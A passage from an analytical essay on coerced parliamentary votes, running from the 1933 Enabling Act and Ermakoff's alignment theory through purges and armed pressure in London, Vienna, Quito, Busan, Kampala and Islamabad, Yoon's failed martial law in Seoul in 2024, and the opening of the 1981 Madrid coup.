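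The evidence for alignment is much weaker for the 57. They wrote their answers on separate slips, so they were not following one another's public declarations at that moment. They may have sounded each other out earlier or guessed which way the party was going, or they may have reached the same view independently. Nobody measured their thresholds, and one can always invent a set of thresholds that would produce a unanimous vote.

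### Which way a group goes

The journal *Social Science History* published a symposium on Ermakoff's book in 2010. The title of one contribution, *Abdication, Collective Alignment, and the Problem of Directionality*, refers to the basic problem that the wish to act together does not determine what the group will do.

Suppose the ten deputies keep their original thresholds from 0 to 9, but each will follow colleagues in either direction. If A declares against the bill, B follows, then C, and the group rejects it unanimously. Both real parties ended up united, the Centre for the act and the Social Democrats against it. Alignment can help explain why each party was united, but not why the two took opposite sides.

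Another symposium piece, *Interest, Collusion, and Alignment*, describes Ermakoff's theory as a formal one that applies to any group facing persecution, inside or outside a parliament. A theory that general leaves out what the threat was, what the other side offered and what the group's members believed, so it will have trouble predicting their choice.

Ermakoff suggests part of an answer in his Politika article. On the night of 4 August 1789, nobles in the French National Assembly heard a proposal to abolish feudal rights, and speeches against feudal abuses angered many of them. Then the duc du Châtelet announced that he was giving up his own rights, and other nobles followed. Ermakoff places the turning point at a public statement made during general hesitation. On this view, a group's direction can depend on who speaks while the others are undecided.

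That fits the Social Democrats, whose chairman spoke early and forcefully for attending and voting no, but it fits the Centre less well. In the morning meeting, Kaas refused to recommend how to vote, while Brüning, a former chancellor, spoke strongly against the bill. If an open statement by a respected colleague had been enough, the undecided deputies might have followed Brüning.

Kaas was probably less neutral than the minutes suggest. On 24 March he wrote to an acquaintance that he himself had brought about the party's decision. In April Bachem heard third-hand that Kaas had argued for a yes vote before the Reichstag opened, and had struck the table and asked Brüning who was leader of the party.

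Siebert's version of the "depersonalized" remark also suggests that Kaas was asking the deputies to vote yes together. In the German text, which Ermakoff prints in a note, Kaas speaks of depersonalising the vote "in der Annahme des Ermächtigungsgesetzes" (in adopting the Enabling Act). Ermakoff, however, takes him to mean that the deputies should act together whichever course they chose.

Many deputies followed Kaas, who could point to the danger to the party, Hitler's promises and the hope of influencing the new government, while Brüning could offer only an honourable defeat. Fear, misjudgement and sympathy can therefore explain why the majority leaned towards yes, and alignment can explain why the minority joined it.

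### Reasons given after the vote

Brüning's later explanations of the yes vote differ widely. In 1947 he wrote that twelve deputies had voted yes only because they feared the arrest of Social Democrats such as Rudolf Hilferding. In 1951 he blamed middle-party deputies who could not face going back to a workbench or a junior civil service post. In 1953, according to the journalist P. W. Wenger, he said that Hitler had made 60 to 80 passports for Social Democratic leaders depend on a united Centre vote. The Social Democrat Fritz Heine called that story an invention from beginning to end.

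Kaiser also overstated the opposition in his later recollection. He remembered 15 no votes and five blank slips, but a handwritten note by the deputy Ernst Föhr, which Morsey accepts, records nine no votes and five blank slips. In 1966 another former deputy, August Wegmann, asked who could have foreseen that Hitler would break his solemn promises, although Brüning had warned the party on the morning of the vote that nothing guaranteed them.

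The deputies began to justify themselves long before anyone investigated them. On 27 March Dessauer assured Brüning that he had acted rightly, because this had not been the time for martyrdom. On 5 April several Centre newspapers printed an article by Kaas arguing that the president's influence would limit the act. A week earlier, Hindenburg had written to Brüning that Hitler was willing to consult him as president but was not formally obliged to do so.

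Ermakoff observes that people who have given in tend to adopt beliefs that fit what they have done. Deputies' writings from before the vote are therefore especially valuable, because the deputies did not yet have a decision to defend. Bolz, for example, wrote to his wife on 21 March that whatever the party did would be disastrous.

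## Other assemblies that voted after purges or under guard

Hitler's government used arrests, threats and a rule change together, so it is hard to judge how much each contributed. The methods are easier to tell apart in six other cases. In London in 1648, Vienna in 1934 and Quito in 2007, soldiers or officials removed members. In Busan in 1952 and Kampala in 1966, members voted with troops or police outside. In Islamabad in 2024, the opposition accused the authorities of abducting members, and the government denied it.

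Only the Vienna vote was an enabling vote in the full sense. The purged chamber in London claimed the powers of the king and the House of Lords. The other four cases concerned constitutional change, including an amendment in Islamabad that altered the courts.

### Soldiers at the door in London

By late 1648 the English Parliament's army had defeated King Charles I in two civil wars, and the House of Commons was still negotiating with him. On 5 December the Commons voted 129 to 83 that the king's answers were good enough to continue the talks. The army's leaders wanted to put him on trial.

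The next morning Colonel Thomas Pride's soldiers blocked the way into the chamber. Pride had a list of members the army considered enemies. According to History of Parliament's *6 December, 1648* (2012), Lord Grey of Groby, who knew the members' faces better, stood with him to identify them. The soldiers locked up the most outspoken members and turned many more away. The prisoners' own account, *The Parliament under the Power of the Sword*, describes soldiers pulling out of the House two members who were looking out at the door.

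The House of Commons Journal records that the remaining members sent the Serjeant, their own officer, to fetch their imprisoned colleagues. An army officer told the Serjeant that he could not release the prisoners without orders. The House then asked a committee to confer with the general, Thomas Fairfax, about their release, and heard the army's proposals the same day.

Historians disagree about how many members the soldiers stopped. UK Parliament's *Pride's Purge, 'the Rump' and regicide* gives 45 arrested and 186 excluded, with another 86 leaving in protest. The first two figures total 231, as in David Underdown's history of the purge. A newer list, *Members excluded at Pride's Purge, December 1648* (2023), has 209. The army's own lists have not survived. Writers hostile to the army compiled those published at the time, and hindsight and political calculation influenced the lists of 1659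 and 1660. The excluded members' *A Solemn Protestation of the Imprisoned and secluded Members* gives their number only as "above one hundred".

About 470 members were entitled to sit, so the soldiers stopped fewer than half of them. History of Parliament's figure of two thirds makes sense if it includes the 86 who left in protest, for a total of 317. Others stayed away because they expected the soldiers to stop them, and some had given up attending long before. The purge removed about 270 members for good, and nearly 100 more stayed away until after the king's execution.

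The voting rules made this kind of exclusion very effective. The Commons decided by a simple majority of those voting, and its quorum had been 40 since 1641, so 21 votes could be enough. To reverse the vote of 5 December, the army needed to keep out only 47 of the 129 members in the majority, if everyone else attended and voted as before. It stopped more than four times that number. But its leaders could not know who would attend, and they wanted a House that would try a king, a much bigger step than ending negotiations.

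On 13 December the purged House declared the vote of 5 December void. In early January the few peers still sitting in the Lords rejected the plan for a trial. The House of Commons Journal records that on 4 January the Commons ordered the door shut and told members not to leave. They then resolved that the people were the source of all just power, that the Commons represented them, and that whatever the Commons enacted was law even without the consent of the king or the Lords.

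Two days later the Commons passed the act setting up the court. The House of Commons Journal records no vote count for it, though a figure of 29 to 26 is in circulation. If that figure is right, 55 members voted, well above the quorum but less than an eighth of those entitled to sit, and two supporters could have defeated the act by changing sides. The king was beheaded on 30 January, and in March the House passed acts abolishing the monarchy and the House of Lords.

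The army removed its opponents only once, but the House then screened members who wanted to return. From February 1649, they had to record their dissent from the vote of 5 December before they could sit again. William Prynne, one of the imprisoned members, refused to recognize the House's authority. When the House asked whether he had written a pamphlet attacking that authority, he replied that he would answer only when a lawful authority commanded him to.

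### Cancelled seats in Vienna

The Austrian government defeated its opponents in street fighting, then formally removed them from the legislature. The Social Democrats held 72 of the 165 seats in the National Council, Austria's lower house. On 4 March 1933 the council's three presidents resigned one after another during a dispute over a close vote, each hoping to help his own side. The law did not provide for a chamber without a president. Chancellor Engelbert Dollfuss declared that parliament had eliminated itself and began to rule by decree under an emergency law from the First World War. When opposition deputies tried to resume the sitting on 15 March, he sent police to stop them.

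In February 1934 Austrian government forces defeated the Social Democrats' armed league in four days of fighting. The government banned the party and annulled its seats by decree. On 30 April it called the remaining deputies together to approve its decrees and pass an enabling law. Rudolf Ramek, one of the three parliamentary presidents who had resigned, took the chair. For over a year the government had held that the resignations prevented parliament from meeting, but it disregarded them for this session.

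Under the constitution, a constitutional law needed at least half the members present and two thirds of the votes cast. Seventy-six deputies attended, and the law passed by 74 votes to 2. With the old membership of 165, the quorum would have been 83, seven more than attended. Cancelling the 72 Social Democratic seats reduced the membership to 93 and the quorum to 47.

The cancelled seats mattered even more to the two-thirds majority. If all the Social Democrats had attended and voted no, 148 deputies would have taken part and the bill, which received 74 votes, would have needed 99. Even if all 93 other deputies had supported it, they would have been 17 votes short of two thirds of a full chamber. In Berlin, by contrast, the government would still have won if every left-wing deputy had attended and the other parties had voted as they did.

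The law gave the cabinet the powers of parliament, including the power to change the constitution. A new authoritarian constitution took effect the next day. The old constitution required a referendum for a total revision, but the government did not hold one.

The vote gave Dollfuss's government a claim to legal continuity with the republic. He did not need the vote to rule, since he had already governed without parliament for more than a year. The claim depended on accepting that a cabinet could cancel nearly half the seats in a legislature and treat the remaining members as the full body.

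### Substitute deputies in Quito

Rafael Correa became president of Ecuador in January 2007 and called a referendum on electing an assembly to write a new constitution. His opponents controlled the 100-member Congress. The electoral tribunal first sent the proposal to Congress, which approved a referendum but wanted to limit the new assembly's powers. The tribunal then called the vote on Correa's terms. In response, the congressional majority voted to replace the tribunal's president.

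On 7 March the tribunal dismissed 57 deputies for interfering with an election. That left 43, short of the 51 needed for a quorum. Police kept the dismissed deputies out of the building, and Congress could not meet.

Ecuadorian deputies had substitutes, elected with them from the same party lists. On 20 March about 20 substitutes took the vacant seats, more than enough to restore the quorum. The dismissals had given members of the opposition parties a reason to cooperate, because a substitute could become a deputy only by attending and taking the oath.

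No single vote transferred the powers of Ecuador's Congress, so attendance mattered more than any vote count. Once the quorum was restored, Correa had a Congress that would not obstruct the referendum. In April the Constitutional Tribunal ordered the return of most of the dismissed deputies, and Congress responded by removing the judges.

Voters approved the new assembly on 15 April by 87% to 13%, on a turnout of 71%. The government therefore had much stronger support among the public than in Congress, and it probably would have won a referendum whenever it held one. But the deputies had also been elected, and the dispute was partly about who could limit the new assembly. That assembly dissolved Congress on 29 November.

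### Standing to vote in Busan

During the Korean War, South Korea's government and National Assembly moved to the southern port of Busan. Under the 1948 constitution the Assembly elected the president. President Syngman Rhee had lost its support and wanted voters to elect him directly. On 18 January 1952 the Assembly rejected his amendment by 143 votes to 19.

Rhee declared martial law around Busan in late May. Military police stopped a bus carrying about 50 assemblymen and towed it away with them inside. The authorities detained around a dozen members and accused some of taking part in a communist plot. Others went into hiding.

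An amendment needed the votes of two thirds of the full membership, so members in hiding or in custody could not help Rhee pass one. Police searched for absent members and escorted them to the Assembly, and the authorities released detained members so they could take part.

On 4 July, with police and soldiers surrounding the building, members voted on a revised amendment by standing up. Of the 166 present, 163 supported it, none opposed it and three abstained. The Assembly had 210 seats, but North Korean forces had killed or abducted several members. Two thirds of 210 is 140, so the amendment passed even when the missing members' seats are counted.

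A standing vote can be more intimidating than a roll call, because a member who stays seated is visible while the vote is still going on. Here 24 members would have had to stay seated to bring the yes votes below 140, and nobody could be confident that 23 others would.

Rhee had gained 144 votes since January, but fear may not account for all of them. The July text was a compromise that introduced direct elections but also let the Assembly bring down the cabinet, a power many of his opponents had wanted. Some members may have preferred it to the January bill, but that cannot explain why the authorities had to deliver members under escort or why nobody voted against it.

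The amendment took away the Assembly's power to choose the president. On 5 August Rhee won the direct election with 74.6% of the vote.

### Two thirds of 203

Two years later Rhee wanted to run for a third term, which the constitution did not allow. His party proposed an amendment exempting the country's first president, Rhee himself, from the term limit. By then the Assembly had moved back to Seoul and had 203 members. On 27 November 1954, 135 members voted for the amendment, 60 voted against and seven abstained.

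Two thirds of 203 is 135.33, so the amendment needed 136 votes, and the deputy speaker declared that it had failed. Two days later he reversed himself. The government's supporters argued that 135.33 should be rounded to the nearest whole number, 135. Opposition members walked out, and those who remained voted 123 to 2 to correct the record.

Rounding to the nearest whole number is reasonable when a small error in either direction is acceptable, but not for a minimum, because any number below it fails. The 135 votes were 66.5% of the membership, less than the two thirds the constitution required. Applied generally, the government's method would lower the requirement by one vote in a chamber of 203, where two thirds is 135.33, or 200, where it is 133.33. In a chamber of 202, two thirds is 134.67, so rounding to the nearest number and rounding up both give 135.

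The amendment's supporters were able to reverse the result without soldiers because the presiding officer was willing to announce a different one and a majority was willing to accept it. Rhee ran again in 1956 and won.

### An unread constitution in Kampala

In early February 1966 Uganda's parliament voted almost unanimously for an inquiry into allegations that Prime Minister Milton Obote and a senior army officer, Idi Amin, had profited from gold smuggled out of the Congo. On 22 February Obote had five of his ministers arrested at a cabinet meeting. Two days later he suspended the constitution, and soon took over the president's powers.

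Obote brought a new constitution to Uganda's parliament on 15 April, with troops around the building and military aircraft overhead. Members had not read it, and he told them they would find copies in their pigeonholes afterwards. Ugandans still call it the pigeonhole constitution. Opposition members walked out, and the rest adopted it by 55 votes to 4.

Uganda's 1962 constitution required two thirds of all members of parliament to vote for an amendment, and some provisions also needed the consent of the country's kingdoms. Parliament had 91 seats, so an amendment needed 61 votes. Obote had 55, six too few. That would have been enough if the constitution had required only two thirds of the 59 members voting, which was 40.

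Obote answered that parliament was replacing the old constitution, not amending it. On that view, the old constitution's amendment rule no longer applied, but the rules that gave parliament its authority no longer applied either. The courts later had to decide whether the new constitution was law.

The new constitution made Obote executive president and ended the federal arrangements that had protected the kingdom of Buganda. It lasted only until 1967, when another replaced it.

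The troops' effect on the vote is less clear than in Busan. Obote's party had a majority, and some members would have supported him anyway. The February arrests had also shown that even a minister was not safe. But withholding the text suggests that Obote wanted members to vote on whether they supported him, since they could not have been persuaded by the details of a document they had not seen.

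### A margin of one in Islamabad

Pakistan's 26th Amendment passed the Senate on 20 October 2024 and the National Assembly in the early hours of the next day. It gave a parliamentary committee the power to choose the chief justice from the Supreme Court's three most senior judges. It also changed the body that appoints judges and created special benches for constitutional cases.

The constitution requires votes from two thirds of the total membership of each chamber, which meant 64 of the 96 senators and 224 of the 336 members of the National Assembly.

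| Chamber | Yes | No | Needed | Votes to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate | 65 | 4 | 64 | 1 |
| National Assembly | 225 | 12 | 224 | 1 |

Pakistan Tehreek-e-Insaf, the party of the imprisoned former prime minister Imran Khan, accused the authorities of abducting its members and their relatives to obtain votes. Akhtar Mengal, who led a small party from Balochistan, said his two senators were under duress. Both voted for the amendment against the party's instructions. The government denied abducting or coercing anyone.

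Most of the votes have an ordinary explanation. The governing coalition supported its own bill and won over a religious party after weeks of negotiation, in which it gave up a plan for a separate constitutional court. The allegations concern the few votes it still lacked. The bill passed the Senate with one vote to spare. Without Mengal's two senators it would have had 63 votes and failed, so if their votes were coerced, coercion decided the result.

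A change in the counting rules also helped. In 2022 the Supreme Court had held that votes cast against a party's instructions on a constitutional amendment did not count. On 3 October 2024, less than three weeks before the vote, the court set that ruling aside. Members who defected could still lose their seats, but their votes now counted, which gave a government reason to persuade or threaten them.

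Eleven Senate seats belonging to the province of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa were vacant because of a delayed election. The rule still counted them when setting the number of votes required, which made it harder for the government to pass the bill. If the rule had counted only the 85 senators in office, the bill would have needed 57 votes and would have passed without the two disputed ones.

### Which methods needed armed men

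| Vote | Pressure or exclusion | Result | What the government or army relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, January 1649 | 209 to 231 members stopped | Passed, no count recorded | Soldiers at the door |
| Vienna, April 1934 | 72 seats annulled | 74 to 2 | A decree, after a military victory |
| Busan, July 1952 | Arrests and escorts | 163 to 0, 3 abstentions | Soldiers and police |
| Seoul, November 1954 | None needed for the reversal | 135 to 60, 7 abstentions | The presiding officer |
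| Kampala, April 1966 | Ministers arrested, troops outside | 55 to 4 | Soldiers and an unread text |
| Quito, March 2007 | 57 deputies dismissed | Quorum restored | The electoral tribunal, then police |
| Islamabad, October 2024 | Alleged abductions, denied | 65 to 4 and 225 to 12 | Disputed |

Governments that could cancel legislators' seats beforehand needed fewer armed men when the assembly met. Pride's soldiers had to recognise and stop individual members, because those members still had a right to enter. In Vienna the Social Democrats had already lost their seats when the chamber met. In Quito a tribunal dismissed deputies, but they did not accept its decision, and police still had to keep them out.

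The voting rule also helps explain the choice of method. London's low quorum and Vienna's attendance rule made it useful to exclude opponents. In Busan and Islamabad, the required majority was a share of the full membership, so it was more useful to get opponents to vote yes. This fits Rhee's police escorts and the allegation that the Pakistani authorities abducted members to obtain their votes. Kampala is the exception, because Obote did not have enough votes under the old rule and abandoned it.

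Three of the assemblies had recently acted against the person or group that later prevailed. The Commons had voted to continue talks with the king, the assembly in Busan had rejected Rhee's amendment, and Uganda's parliament had voted to investigate Obote. These earlier votes are better evidence of coercion than a lopsided final count, because a popular proposal can also win by a wide margin. The comparison is imperfect because the question had changed each time and, in London, so had the membership.

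### The missing failures

These six cases are included because the government or army got its way. They show how coercion can work and which rules governments and armies can exploit, but not how often it works, because there may have been many failed attempts for every success.

Datasets of self-coups, in which a sitting leader seizes more power illegally, include failures. John Joseph Chin and Joe Wright, political scientists who compile one, wrote in Asia Times in December 2024 that they had recorded 46 attempts by democratically elected leaders since 1945. More than four in five succeeded, compared with about half of ordinary coups. At least 37 therefore succeeded and at most nine failed, so reclassifying a handful of cases would change the rate noticeably.

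The number of self-coups depends heavily on the definition. Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, combined eight datasets with original research and counted 147 between 1950 and 2022. He included national leaders of every kind, while Chin and Wright's figure covers only elected ones. He also found large discrepancies between the existing datasets.

Neither total is a count of coerced votes. Chin and Wright report that just over half of the attempts in democracies targeted the courts or the legislature, while about 40% targeted elections. A leader who attacks a legislature may close it instead of forcing it to vote, as President Kais Saied did in Tunisia in 2021. Chin and Wright exclude changes made by constitutional procedures, so whether a case like the one in Islamabad belongs in their data depends on whether the allegations are true. The London and Vienna cases predate the period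 covered by either dataset, and the officers behind Pride's Purge were not a sitting government.

Some failures also go unrecorded, because a president can threaten a few deputies in private, and if they refuse there may be no arrest or vote. The Cline Center, which runs another coup dataset, tries to capture some of these cases by recording thwarted conspiracies as well as failed and successful coups. But successful private threats can be just as hard to detect, because the members who gave in have reason to keep quiet. The missing cases could therefore make coercion look either more or less effective than it is.

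The success rate is also skewed because leaders choose when to try, and better records would not fix this. Chin and Wright note that a leader who attempts a self-coup presumably expects to win, and that most failures happen when military and party elites defect. GIGA Focus Asia reports a scholarly consensus that an attempt needs at least tacit support from the security forces, although South Korea's attempt failed in December 2024 despite loyal commanders in key posts. Leaders who doubt their soldiers' loyalty will often not try. The rate of four in five therefore applies to leaders who thought they could succeed, and would be too high for a leader picked at random.

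## Soldiers at the National Assembly in Seoul, December 2024

South Korea's failed attempt in December 2024 is unusually well documented. On the night of 3 December, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers and police to the National Assembly. Four months later, the Constitutional Court removed him from office after hearing 16 witnesses (Hong, *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*). In February 2026, a criminal court sentenced him to life in prison.

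The courts found that Yoon used the troops to stop Assembly members from voting to end martial law. He already had extensive powers under martial law and was not asking the Assembly for new ones.

### A rule that made absence useful to the president

Article 77 of South Korea's constitution requires the president to lift martial law if the National Assembly votes to end it by "a majority of the total members" (English text published by UNHCR, the UN refugee agency).

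The Assembly has 300 seats, so the motion to end martial law needed 151 votes. The main opposition Democratic Party held 170 seats, according to Asia News Network's *Constitutional Court dismisses impeachment of South Korean PM Han Duck-soo* (2025). The party could pass the motion alone if no more than 19 of its members were absent.

The full-membership rule had hindered President Rhee in Busan, but it helped Yoon because he wanted the motion to fail. If he could keep enough members out of the chamber, he did not have to change anyone's vote.

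In the end 190 members voted, all of them to lift martial law. At least 20 therefore came from outside the Democratic Party.

| Members kept out, of the 190 | Votes left | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 190 | passes by 39 |
| 14 | 176 | passes by 25 |
| 39 | 151 | passes exactly |
| 40 | 150 | fails by 1 |

The soldiers' task would have been much harder if the motion had needed only a majority of those present, with a quorum of 60. They would then have had to keep out 131 of the 190 legislators to prevent a quorum.

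### The night of 3 December

Yoon announced martial law on television shortly before 10.30 p.m. At about 11.30 the martial law command issued a decree banning political activity, including the National Assembly's, according to Asia Business Daily's *From Midnight Martial Law to Yoon's Impeachment*. The decree threatened violators with punishment, so under its terms, any member who took part in a vote to lift martial law was committing an offence. The Constitutional Court later held that the ban violated the Assembly's right to demand an end to martial law.

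According to the court's ruling, translated in Asia Business Daily's *Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling*, Yoon telephoned the national police chief, Cho Ji-ho, six times, and Cho ordered a complete blockade of the Assembly. Some members got in by climbing over the fences, but others never did. Soldiers landed in the grounds by helicopter, and some broke windows to enter the main building.

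The criminal court gave more detailed findings in a summary read out by the presiding judge, Jee Kui-youn, which appears in full in Asia Business Daily's *Seizing Parliament Is Equivalent to Treason*. The court found that special forces had orders to force out the people inside and stop others from entering. The defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, read the head of military counterintelligence a list of 14 people to arrest. The arrest teams understood that they were to arrest three people first: the Speaker, Woo Won-shik; the opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung; and the leader of Yoon's own party, Han Dong-hoon.

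Those arrests alone could not have removed enough votes to defeat the motion. Even if all 14 people had been among the 190 who voted, 176 votes would have remained. Arresting the Speaker might have delayed the vote, but the government still needed to keep many ordinary members out of the chamber or remove them from it.

That was the purpose of the order Yoon gave to Kwak Jong-keun, who led the Special Warfare Command. A week later, Kwak told the Assembly's defence committee that Yoon had called him on a secure phone, said the quorum for the vote did not seem to have been met yet, and told him to break down the door quickly and drag out the people inside (Asia Business Daily, *Phone Call Revealed at National Defense Committee*). By "quorum" Yoon evidently meant the 151 members needed to pass the motion. The Constitutional Court accepted that he gave the order because the Assembly had not yet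 reached that number.

Yoon also called Lee Jin-woo, head of the Capital Defense Command. An officer named Oh, who overheard the calls, testified that Yoon wanted four soldiers to drag out each lawmaker, according to Asia News Network's *Former South Korean president Yoon considered 2nd martial law declaration*. Oh said that in a later call Yoon told Lee to keep trying to get in even if the motion passed, because Yoon could declare martial law two or three more times.

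The members voted at about 1 a.m. on 4 December, roughly two and a half hours after the declaration. The soldiers withdrew, and Yoon's cabinet lifted martial law before dawn.

### The insurrection judgment

On 19 February 2026, the Seoul Central District Court convicted Yoon of leading an insurrection. It sentenced Kim Yong-hyun to 30 years in prison and gave 18 years to Noh Sang-won, a former military intelligence commander who had discussed the plan with him. Cho Ji-ho received 12 years, the Seoul police chief 10, and the officer in charge of the Assembly's police guards 3. The court acquitted two other defendants because the evidence did not show that they knew and shared the plan's purpose.

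The court found Yoon's conduct criminal because he sent troops to the Assembly to prevent it from functioning for a considerable time. It inferred that purpose from the decree, the troops' missions, and the lack of any plan to withdraw them. Without one, the Assembly could resume work only when Yoon allowed it. The court did not hold that an unlawful declaration of martial law is always insurrection. According to Verfassungsblog's *The Price of Constitutional Subversion* (2026), it thought such a rule would deter presidents from using the army against a real threat.

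South Korean law also requires a "riot", meaning force or threats serious enough to disturb the peace of a region. The court found that the arrival of armed troops, the scuffles at the building and the dispatch of vehicles carrying equipment for arrests met this definition, which does not require gunfire.

Yoon argued that soldiers with unloaded weapons could not carry out an insurrection. According to Dong-A Ilbo, the court's written judgment responded to this argument in discussing the National Election Commission, another target that night, where ten soldiers had entered the offices carrying unloaded guns. The court said that this was enough to frighten an ordinary person, who could not be expected to know whether the guns were loaded. The same reasoning would also apply to a member of parliament who meets armed soldiers in a corridor.

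When sentencing Yoon, the court gave him credit for ordering the troops not to carry live ammunition. It also believed officers who said he had told them by phone to get through the Assembly's doors, by firing guns if necessary. Both findings can be true if he gave the ammunition order beforehand and made the calls once the operation was failing. But in that case the ammunition order is weak evidence of how much force he was prepared to accept by 1 a.m.

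### Yoon's defence and the appeal

Yoon says he declared martial law to warn the public that the opposition was abusing its majority, and that he sent the troops only to keep order. He had a real grievance, because the Assembly had introduced 22 impeachment motions against officials since he took office. The Constitutional Court said this raised concerns that impeachment was being used for political pressure.

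The Constitutional Court replied that only two impeachment cases were under way when Yoon declared martial law, and that the disputed budget for 2025 had passed only a committee. Yoon could also send bills back to the Assembly. The Constitutional Court and the criminal court both held that the law does not recognise martial law as a warning. The criminal court added that Yoon was confusing his motive, which may have been sincere, with his purpose in sending the soldiers.

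The phone calls are the evidence hardest to reconcile with his account. He did not need to prevent a vote to draw attention to a dispute, or to drag members from their own chamber to keep order. His lawyer, Seok Dong-hyun, denied that the president had ever used the words "arrest them" or "drag them out", according to The Korea Times (2024). The criminal court believed the officers. Kwak had said "personnel" in some of his testimony, and the judges concluded that the word meant lawmakers.

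The court sided with Yoon on one important point, rejecting the prosecution's claim that he had spent about a year preparing a long-term dictatorship. The prosecution had relied partly on a notebook kept by Noh, but the court could not tell when Noh had written it. The court also found the measures too crude to have been planned for that long. It found that Yoon decided only on 1 December, two days before the declaration, to take control of the Assembly by force if necessary.

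Both sides appealed. Yoon's lawyers promised to show errors of fact and law (Kim, 2026, *Former President Yoon files appeal against insurrection trial verdict*). Prosecutors have again asked for the death penalty, and the Seoul High Court will give its verdict on 26 January 2027 (The Korea Times, *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case*). The criminal court's findings are provisional until then.

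Other cases against Yoon have progressed further. On 4 December 2026 the High Court cut his sentence from 30 years to 23 in a separate case, in which he was charged with ordering drone flights over Pyongyang to create a pretext for martial law, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026). Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* reports that the Supreme Court has also upheld a seven-year term for offences that include denying cabinet members their right to deliberate on the declaration. That ruling is final, but it does not decide whether he led an insurrection.

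### Officers who delayed or refused

The Constitutional Court credited the quick vote to citizens' resistance and to soldiers and police who performed their duties passively. Yoon's top commanders needed lower-ranking officers to carry out the operation.

Kwak said that after Yoon's call he asked his field commanders about firing warning shots or cutting off the electricity, and that they told him they could not. Kim Hyun-tae, who led a special forces unit at the Assembly, testified that he warned Kwak that pushing further would be dangerous, and that Kwak told him not to proceed. The Korea Times (2024) reports that Kwak missed a third call from the president.

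Brigadier General Lee Sang-hyun, one of Kwak's subordinates, gave an account less flattering to Kwak. He said Kwak phoned him between 12.50 and 1 a.m. and passed on the president's order to break down the door and drag out the lawmakers, cutting the power if necessary. Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sanghyun, Commander of the 1st Airborne Brigade, Testifies* notes that this was just before the vote. Kwak may have relayed the order and then changed his mind. Either way, the order reached Lee so late that his brigade would have had only minutes to carry it out, even if it obeyed.

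Colonel Cho Seong-hyun of the Capital Defense Command told his troops not to cross the Seogang Bridge, on the way to the Assembly. I-CONnect's *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* presents him as one of the night's hidden heroes for this, but in 2026 a special prosecutor charged him with taking part in the insurrection. According to Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge*, the prosecution argues that his conduct "cannot be seen as refusal of orders".

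Herald Business' *Cho Seong-hyeon faces insurrection charges for relaying order to deploy troops* reports that Cho told the units waiting at the bridge to leave their guns and blank rounds in the vehicles and take batons. That could have been an attempt to prevent bloodshed, but it would also make sense if the soldiers were about to drag people out of a building by hand.

According to Financial News (2025), the police chief, Cho Ji-ho, testified that he ignored an order to help arrest lawmakers because it felt wrong. His officers still blockaded the Assembly as ordered, and he was convicted for it. The commander of the Assembly's police guards also enforced the blockade but quietly let some lawmakers and officials in. Neither man openly defied the president, but a blockade that let some lawmakers through was of little use to Yoon, because 151 members were enough to defeat him.

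### Barricades, crowds and broadcasts

Lawmakers and citizens barricaded the entrances, according to Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea*. Members' aides stacked furniture behind the doors and sprayed fire extinguishers at the soldiers. The barricades could not have held off special forces for long, but the members inside only needed time for enough colleagues to arrive and for the Speaker to put the motion to a vote.

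The crowd outside increased the force the soldiers would have needed. Without live ammunition, the soldiers could push through unarmed people or wait, and pushing harder meant injuring civilians. The crowd's influence therefore depended partly on the restraint Yoon and his minister had ordered. The crowd might have achieved much less against troops willing to shoot.

Live broadcasts probably helped gather the crowd. Lee Jae-myung streamed his journey to the Assembly, asked people to join him there and filmed himself climbing the fence. Soldiers also knew that cameras were recording them, but the evidence that this changed their conduct is indirect. The Constitutional Court did not mention the broadcasts when it explained why the vote was quick.

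### A plan few people had seen

The criminal court found that Kim Yong-hyun had kept much of the plan from his commanders, for secrecy and because he feared resistance. He hinted at what was coming, and they guessed what he meant but partly hoped it would never happen.

The police chief received a single page listing times and places for the deployment. According to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *South Korean general gives a confused account of a failed crackdown*, Park An-su, the general whom Yoon appointed as martial law commander, told lawmakers that he had been at a loss over how to proceed and still did not know who had sent soldiers into the Assembly. The special forces' helicopters were delayed about 40 minutes because the officer responsible for the capital's restricted airspace refused them entry when nobody would tell him the purpose of the flight.

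Better preparation would have required telling more people, any of whom might have refused or warned the opposition. The planning was therefore poor partly because the planners expected officers to object. The risk of refusal weakened the operation before anyone had refused, but this check exists only while commanders need other people's cooperation.

### What a trial cannot settle

A trial is good at establishing who gave an order, when it arrived and what the recipient did next. The judge explained that the law punishes insurrection for the danger it creates, even if no harm follows, so the criminal court did not have to decide whether the soldiers could have stopped the vote.

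Officers who described their own reluctance were speaking under the threat of prosecution, so they had good reason to say they had refused. The court noted discrepancies between the commanders' statements, and some witnesses also contradicted each other about later events. Asia Business Daily's *Generals Involved in Martial Law Whose Testimonies Contradict Each Other* quotes an operations officer who, when asked about an order at around 2 a.m., after the vote, said he had been told to check which personnel were available for deployment. Testimony about what the president said is somewhat stronger because several officers from different commands gave similar accounts, but they too could reduce their own responsibility by blaming their superiors.

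Even honest witnesses could not say which cause was decisive. Kwak's troops would still have had to get past the barricades if they had obeyed at once, and his field commanders might still have refused to drag anyone out even without the barricades. The officers had seen the crowd by then, and nobody can know what they would have done if it had not been there.

The margin of 40 also has limits. It is the number of absences that would have defeated one vote, and it doesn't measure how close Yoon came to keeping martial law in force. The figure holds only if nobody outside would have replaced the members whom soldiers removed, and some members were still trying to get in. If the vote had failed at 1 a.m., the Assembly might have tried again later, and Yoon might have made more arrests in the meantime.

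### Madrid and San Salvador

On 23 February 1981, Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero led about 200 Civil Guards into Spain's Congress of Deputies in Madrid while it was voting on whether to make Leopoldo Calvo-Sotelo prime minister. They fired into the ceiling and held the deputies overnight, but failed to achieve their aim despite having full control of the chamber.

The conspirators disagreed about what to do with their captives. General Alfonso Armada arrived that night, hoping to persuade the deputies to let him lead a multiparty government. Tejero refused to let him address them when he learned that the proposed cabinet included Socialists and Communists. King Juan Carlos, the commander-in-chief, appeared on television in uniform after 1 a.m. to oppose the coup, and most of the army stayed in its barracks. Tejero surrendered the next day.

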